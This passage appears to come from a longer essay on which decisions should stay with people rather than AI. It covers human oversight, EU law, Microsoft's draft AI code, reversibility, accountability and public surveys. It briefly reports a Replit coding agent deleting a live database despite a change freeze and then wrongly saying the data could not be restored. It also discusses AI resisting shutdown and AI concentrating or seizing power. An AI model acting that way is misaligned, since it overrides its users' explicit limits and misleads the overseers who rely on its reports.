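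Slowness therefore rules people out of fewer roles than the permissive claim implies. A doctor cannot correct a defibrillator's shock in time, but can explain it to the patient the next day and take responsibility for the settings. A benefits office that wants someone to hear claimants' objections should judge that person by whether claimants get a proper hearing, not just by how many errors the person finds.

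A company may keep an operator mainly to take the blame, without giving them enough time or information to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Holding the operator accountable is fair only if they had a real chance to influence the result, for example by setting the limits beforehand.

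Ben Green, who also worked on the experiment with pretrial risk scores, criticizes oversight rules more harshly. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by providing false reassurance. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when they don't.

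Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. This is slower than hiring a reviewer, but it lets people make their judgments when they have time to think. The grid's system of settings, standards and investigations is closer to this model than to having a person watch each relay. The evidence supports Green's objection to relying on individual reviewers, but it doesn't show that every reviewer is useless. The radiologists and testers failed at spotting errors, which is just one of the nine roles.

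### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit, select job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, and the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

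- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

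Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, which is sensible. A stop button would be useless on a machine that finishes its work in a tenth of a second, so people would have to oversee it mostly by setting limits beforehand and reviewing its decisions afterward. The article's wording seems flexible enough to allow this.

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weaker. Warnings about the COMPAS risk score did not noticeably change people's decisions, and awareness probably won't help someone much on their fiftieth approval of the day. A second reviewer may also help less than expected. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%. But in a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft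 of the Act as an example of how not to regulate these systems.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in section 2. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

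### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published draft rules for the behaviour of its own AI models. The rules will guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main limits. A model must not resist correction or complete shutdown by authorised people, and it must not widen the goals its operators have given it. Any AI agents it passes work to must follow limits at least as strict and also obey shutdown instructions.

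Microsoft's draft code also requires a model to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the breach would let it finish the task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links this rule to concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. If an agent can finish a job only by using a password without permission, it should therefore stop and report that it has failed. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and intends to use the final code in training.

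The code sets limits in advance, but less directly than an engineer sets a relay. Training makes a model more likely to follow a rule but does not guarantee it, so Microsoft would still need outside limits such as sandboxes and restricted access. A model's acceptance of shutdown also helps only if someone realises in time that it should be shut down, and Wiener worried that with fast machines people would realise too late.

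Failing a task is a good default for an agent that writes software or books travel, because its user loses little and can try again. It would be a poor default for a defibrillator, because the patient can die if the device does nothing. People have to decide beforehand what such a device should do when its readings are ambiguous.

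## Criteria for keeping a decision with people

People have time both to sentence criminals and to sort mail, so speed cannot explain why only sentencing should stay with them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a different kind of reason in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), claiming that people should not give certain decisions to computers even if computers could make them.

Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. He was also answering John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in court, but he thought it would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept",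 because it had not lived a human life.

This claim can still hold when a machine decides better, but acting on it then leaves some people worse off. Suppose judges needlessly jail 8 of every 100 defendants awaiting trial, and a program would needlessly jail 4. Keeping the judges means jailing four more people than necessary, and those four might well accept the program's reasons. The same difficulty arises in therapy. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, depression symptoms fell by about half among people who used a chatbot called Therabot, much more than among people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, but many people who need a therapist cannot get one.

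Weizenbaum's claim is therefore hard to defend as an absolute rule where everyone agrees what a better decision would be. It is much stronger where people disagree about that or want something from the decision besides a good result. Six criteria describe these cases more precisely.

### Whether the harm can be undone

In a 2016 letter to shareholders, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos compared decisions to doors. A few are one-way and need slow, careful thought, but most are two-way, and a small team can make them quickly because it can reverse them. The same argument applies to decisions made by AI. If someone can undo a mistake, the only losses are the harm done in the meantime and the effort of putting it right.

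Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a patient needs a shock from an implanted defibrillator. A rule that reserved all irreversible decisions for people would forbid such devices, and would forbid machines from reading cancer scans, however accurate they were. It seems better to require stronger evidence for a machine when its decisions are irreversible than to reserve all those decisions for people.

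Sometimes nobody knows whether a mistake can be undone. In July 2025 an AI programming agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to the agent's messages, he could not restore the data, but he did. Undoing such a deletion depends on having a backup and knowing how to use it, and people can arrange both before they give an agent access to the data.

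### Facts and values

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions that rest on facts from those that rest on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the more accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or an AI. Immigration policy has no single right answer, because it depends on what a country's people care about. For decisions of this second kind, Schneier suggests that people set the rules and that machines apply them, sending hard cases back to people.

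Readers of the essay raised good objections. One was that people's moral judgements are fickle and may depend on whether they have eaten. Another was that a society might find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than those caused by human drivers, even if the cars kill fewer people. The second objection is more serious, because many decisions may mix facts and values too closely for anyone to separate them.

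Liver transplants are a hard example. Since 2018 the British health service has used a formula to offer most donated livers. It predicts how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without the transplant, and the patient with the largest gain comes first. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 4.8 years with one, a gain of 2.3. A 60-year-old who would live 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.4 years with one gains 2.9, and so gets the liver. Yet over a lifetime the younger patient might have gained 30 years and the older one 12.

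Even if both predictions are perfectly accurate, the result depends on the choice of five years. That choice is a judgement about fairness, though it looks like part of a medical calculation. People can keep control of it without ranking the patients by hand, but someone has to notice the choice and make it openly.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Some choices may have no right answer, even for one person who knows all the facts. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to such choices. Its example is a choice between becoming a musician and becoming an accountant, where only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting offers more financial security, and there may be no common scale for weighing the two.

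It is tempting to say that the two careers are then equally good. Chang's argument against this has three steps.

1. Suppose the two careers are equally good.
2. Add $500 a year to the accountant's salary. The improved job is better than the original one, so it must also be better than music.
3. But $500 does not settle the matter, so the careers were not equally good to begin with.

If neither career is better and they are not equal, they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". A person cannot discover which of two such options is right and can only commit to one, which partly decides what kind of person they will be. Kozlovski concludes that an algorithm could easily produce an answer, but anyone who let it choose would give up the power to shape their own life.

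A critic can accept the $500 example and explain it differently. Perhaps one career is better but the person doesn't know which, so a small raise wouldn't remove the doubt either. A machine that knew the person well might then find the answer. The two explanations seem hard to tell apart in a real case.

There is also some evidence that people do no worse when they hand such choices over. In a study published in 2021, the economist Steven Levitt had thousands of volunteers toss a virtual coin over decisions such as whether to leave a job or a partner. People whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make it, and reported being happier six months later. They had agreed to the toss and could ignore the result, so they arguably kept the power that Kozlovski wants to protect. The study counts against forbidding people to delegate their own hard choices, but it doesn't support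 letting an employer or a government make those choices for them.

Kozlovski rejects the simpler idea that people should keep high-stakes decisions, arguing that we already let AI trade shares, assess loans and drive cars. But lenders' use of algorithms does not show that they are right to use them.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

A widely circulated slide from a 1979 IBM training course says that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The philosopher Patrick Lin makes the point more carefully in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), a collection of interviews. He does not think everything needs meaningful human control, but says that without it nobody may know who is responsible.

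An organisation can be held responsible for a machine's decisions without a person making each one. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Medical diagnosis is a harder case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result that no doctor has to interpret. In the main trial it detected 87% of cases. Its maker accepted liability for its errors. If the system misses the damage and the patient goes blind, the company can pay compensation and correct the software, but there is no doctor who examined the photograph and can explain their reasoning. Some patients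 would want that explanation. Many others had not been getting their eyes examined, and for them compensation and corrected software may be enough.

Accountability requires someone with the money to compensate the people harmed and the authority to change or stop the system. It is a reason to keep a decision with a person mainly when those harmed are also entitled to an explanation from someone who used their own judgment.

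### The right to a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. A hearing can bring out facts that are missing from the file. It also shows respect, because the official has to listen to the person who could lose the payments and give them reasons.

Some decisions can take effect before the person affected has a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the importance of the person's interest, the risk of error and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports.

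It is less obvious that the listener has to be human. An AI system can read every document and has no queue of other cases. In experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen and two colleagues found that people thought an AI judge less fair than a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to understand. People may therefore object partly to not being heard and not understanding the decision, and both can also happen with human officials.

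A person in a detention centre might have a choice between seeing a human judge in six months and an AI system tomorrow. Insisting on the judge for the sake of the detainee's dignity would be perverse if the detainee would rather go home. One answer is to let the AI system order a release but not a longer detention, so that only a person can decide against a detainee who wants to be heard. This doesn't help the prosecutor or the public, who may also want to be heard, but they can usually wait for an appeal.

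### Power over many people

A decision about interest rates or police powers affects millions of people who cannot opt out. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of an essay against building superintelligent AI, warns that powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves. In each case most people would lose control over their lives. A ruler who needs thousands of officials and soldiers also depends on their willingness to obey, and AI removes that traditional safeguard.

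Voters can remove a bad government, but they might have no way to remove an AI system that controlled the police and the payment of wages. Even if the system at first governed more wisely than human rulers, who have often used such power terribly, nobody could be sure that it would continue to do so.

Social media feeds are a difficult case for this criterion. Each decision to show one post above another is trivial and easy to reverse, and nobody could rank billions of posts by hand, but together these decisions influence what much of the world reads. A company exercises that influence by choosing its ranking system's aims, for example whether to favour posts that start arguments. Those aims are few and change slowly, so people have plenty of time to set them, and outsiders could review them.

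### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about giving AI decision-making power. That month, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

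*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports Amodei's reply. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Driving is life-critical, but a car's decisions affect only the people near it, the law sets its aims, and regulators can take it off the road. Amodei can therefore consistently support driverless cars and oppose government by AI. The employees' view, as Axios described it, rests on the idea that a superintelligent system would decide better than people even when they had years to think, not on slow human reactions. Their argument for handing power to it would therefore apply to every decision.

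The weakness is that governing consists largely of tasks. A state that lets AI assess taxes, then award benefits, then assign police patrols has delegated only tasks, but at some point AI is running much of the country. The psychologist Joshua Greene had already raised a similar worry nine years earlier, when Conn interviewed him about a principle from the 2017 Asilomar conference that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. Greene took this to mean that machines should make only the decisions people have chosen to let them make, but he wondered how anyone could delegate anything to a flexible, open-ended machine without delegating everything.

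Asking whether people could still take the task back would also make Amodei's distinction firmer. A country that keeps enough trained staff to assess taxes by hand, or with another company's software, has delegated a task. If it has dismissed all those staff and nobody understands the system, it has given away some power, even if nobody voted to do so.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law already uses several of these criteria. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or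 consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The article therefore depends on how serious the effects are and whether the person can get a hearing. It does not mention speed or the machine's accuracy.

Courts have mostly had to decide what counts as a solely automated decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it. In the same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber staff had played little more than a symbolic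 part when the company's software led it to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud. Both courts considered who had really made the decision rather than whether a person had approved it.

In a third case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the credit agency claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much to disclose.

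Article 22 may soon change, because the Commission proposed a revision on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the revision moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and member states largely agreed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but loosens the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

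That clarification matters for the speed criterion because it would let a bank automate loan decisions that its staff have ample time to make. The EU's governments would give the applicant a right to human review afterwards, but would not require a person to make the original decision.

None of this is law yet, so the original wording of Article 22 still applies. Governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed on its own. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Parliament's position was due in February. In early December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest group. Britain has gone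 further than the EU proposes to. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human review, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### What people say they want

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people in the United States about 100 tasks and kept 992 responses, about ten per task. Half the responses were about tasks people would do themselves, and half were about tasks they would ask someone else to do. Respondents chose among four levels of AI involvement, from no AI (1) to AI alone (4). The most common choice was 2, in which a person leads and AI helps, and no task averaged 3.5 or more.

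| Task | Average level |
|---|---|
| Serving on a jury | 1.4 |
| Explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment to a patient | 1.4 |
| Reading bedtime stories to your child | 1.8 |
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 1.8 |
| Diagnosing flu | 2.4 |
| Scheduling an important business meeting | 3.0 |

The averages for single tasks are rough because each is based on about five people's answers, and people often disagreed. Trust in the machine's ability predicted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.52 for their own tasks and 0.59 for other people's, while the measures of risk had no clear link to the answers. The machines of 2019 were far less able than today's, so distrust of them may have been realistic.

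*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026), a newer survey about AI agents, questioned 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 answers. Assuming AI could do the whole task, people wanted it to do all of it in 15.0% of answers, none of it in 16.0%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% wanted no AI at all.

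Trust again mattered most to people's willingness to delegate. Worry that automation would make life less fulfilling slightly reduced that willingness, while privacy concerns made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors. People trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) and a team of a person and an AI (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people want AI to do the work while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to ask before confirming any. However, respondents explicitly asked for approval, review or similar control in only 8.8% of the written answers, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task or act for them. Perhaps people took their own control for granted. Respondents were also fairly keen on AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude.

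Neither survey included questions about deadlines, but the answers fit the restrictive claim poorly. Scheduling is rarely urgent, yet in both surveys it was among the tasks people were happiest to delegate. The surveys provide less evidence about decisions an organisation makes about someone, because most of the questions concerned help with people's own tasks. Someone who is happy to let an agent book their flights may still object when an airline's agent refuses them a refund.

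### Putting the questions in order

The criteria can conflict, so it helps to consider them in order. An organisation would do this once for each kind of decision.

1. Does the decision set aims or rules for many people, or give away power that they could not take back? If so, people should make it, however slow they are.
2. Does it depend on values that nobody has settled beforehand? If so, a person should make it. If it concerns only someone's own life, that person may choose to hand it over.
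3. Would a person's answer come too late, even with earlier warning or a safe way to wait? If so, compare the machine with doing nothing. If not, compare it with a person, and with the two together.
4. Does the machine do better in that comparison? The harder a mistake is to undo, the stronger the evidence should be.
5. Does the person affected have a claim to a hearing? If there is time, a person should hear them before any decision against them takes effect. If there isn't, the machine should take the step that is easiest to reverse, and the hearing should follow promptly.
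6. Will someone with enough money and authority answer for the outcome? If not, the organisation should not delegate.

Speed comes third and affects only what the machine is compared with and whether the hearing comes before or after the decision. An airbag passes all six questions. Its task is clear, it does better than doing nothing, engineers have tested it thoroughly and its manufacturer is liable. Nuclear retaliation fails the first question, so the decision stays with people even if they have only six minutes to make it.

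Someone who cares more about results than about rights might ask these questions in a different order, starting with the fourth and letting a machine's high accuracy outweigh the answers to the others. People may also disagree, on the second question, about when they have settled a value. A formula that officials adopted without discussion, such as one with an unexplained five-year limit, should probably not count.

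### Four decisions

| Decision | Speed criterion | Ordered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | AI may block it, but a person must lift the block | AI may do both, with a person available |
| Sending an ambulance | A person decides | AI may send a free ambulance, and a person makes the hard choices |
| Refusing a loan | A person decides every application | AI may approve, but applicants can have a person review a refusal |
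| Passing a criminal sentence | A person decides | A person decides, but AI may do the calculations |

A bank has only a second or two to approve a card payment, so no employee could check it. Whether the payment is fraudulent is a question of fact, and a customer whose payment is blocked can usually pay again. If missing a fraud costs £100 and blocking a genuine payment causes £2 of trouble, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 2%. Most blocked payments may then be genuine. But if the customer is stranded at night and a block would cause £200 of trouble, the chance of fraud would have to be above about 67% to justify blocking.

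The two approaches differ on how the block should then be lifted. The bank does not have to decide within seconds whether to lift it, so the speed criterion would require an employee to make that decision. It is much more useful to the customer if software lifts the block as soon as they confirm the payment on their phone. Under the fifth question, they should also be able to reach a person if that fails.

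An ambulance dispatcher can usually decide within a minute or two, so the choice stays with them under the speed criterion. But delay is dangerous when someone's heart has stopped, and dispatchers do not always realise that it has. In a 2019 study of about 108,000 emergency calls in Copenhagen, software recognised 84% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers 73%, and the software was about ten seconds faster. About four in five of its alerts were false alarms. In a later randomised trial, dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests when they received the alerts and 91% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

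Since the advice made little difference, there is a case for letting the software send the nearest free ambulance by itself. The dispatcher can call the ambulance back, as long as the system keeps track of it. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service introduced a program that assigned vehicles automatically. It lost track of them and sent several to some calls and none to others, and within two days staff had gone back to doing part of the work by hand. Diverting an ambulance from one patient to another also means choosing who gets scarce care. Kozlovski asks whether it should go to those who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. A health service should settle that publicly beforehand, and where it has not, the dispatcher should decide.

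A bank has days to consider a loan application, so the speed criterion alone would require a person to decide every one. But whether an applicant will repay is largely a question of fact, and few people who get a loan they can afford will ask to discuss it with a person. AI could approve applications within the bank's lending rules. Applicants it would refuse should be told why and be able to make their case to someone who can change the result.

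This costs far less than employing 14 people to review 1,000 applications a week. If the AI would refuse 300 of them and half of those applicants ask for a review, two full-time employees could do the work. The bank should also check a sample of the refusals that nobody disputes, because people often accept wrong decisions, as many Australians did when they paid Robodebt bills they did not owe.

Both approaches leave criminal sentencing with a judge, but the speed criterion does so only because there is time. If a court had so many cases that judges had two minutes for each, a looser version of the criterion that counted throughput would favour handing sentencing to a machine. The ordered questions would still leave it with a judge, because people disagree about what punishment is for, the defendant has a right to be heard, and nobody can give back years spent in prison. The right response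 to the backlog would be to appoint more judges.

Unlike the sentence itself, a prisoner's release date is a question of fact. It follows from the sentence, the time already served and the rules on early release. In the year to March 2025, prisons and courts in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake, in some cases because staff had worked out the date wrongly. The speed criterion would keep the calculation with prison staff because they usually have months to do it, although a tested program would probably make fewer mistakes.
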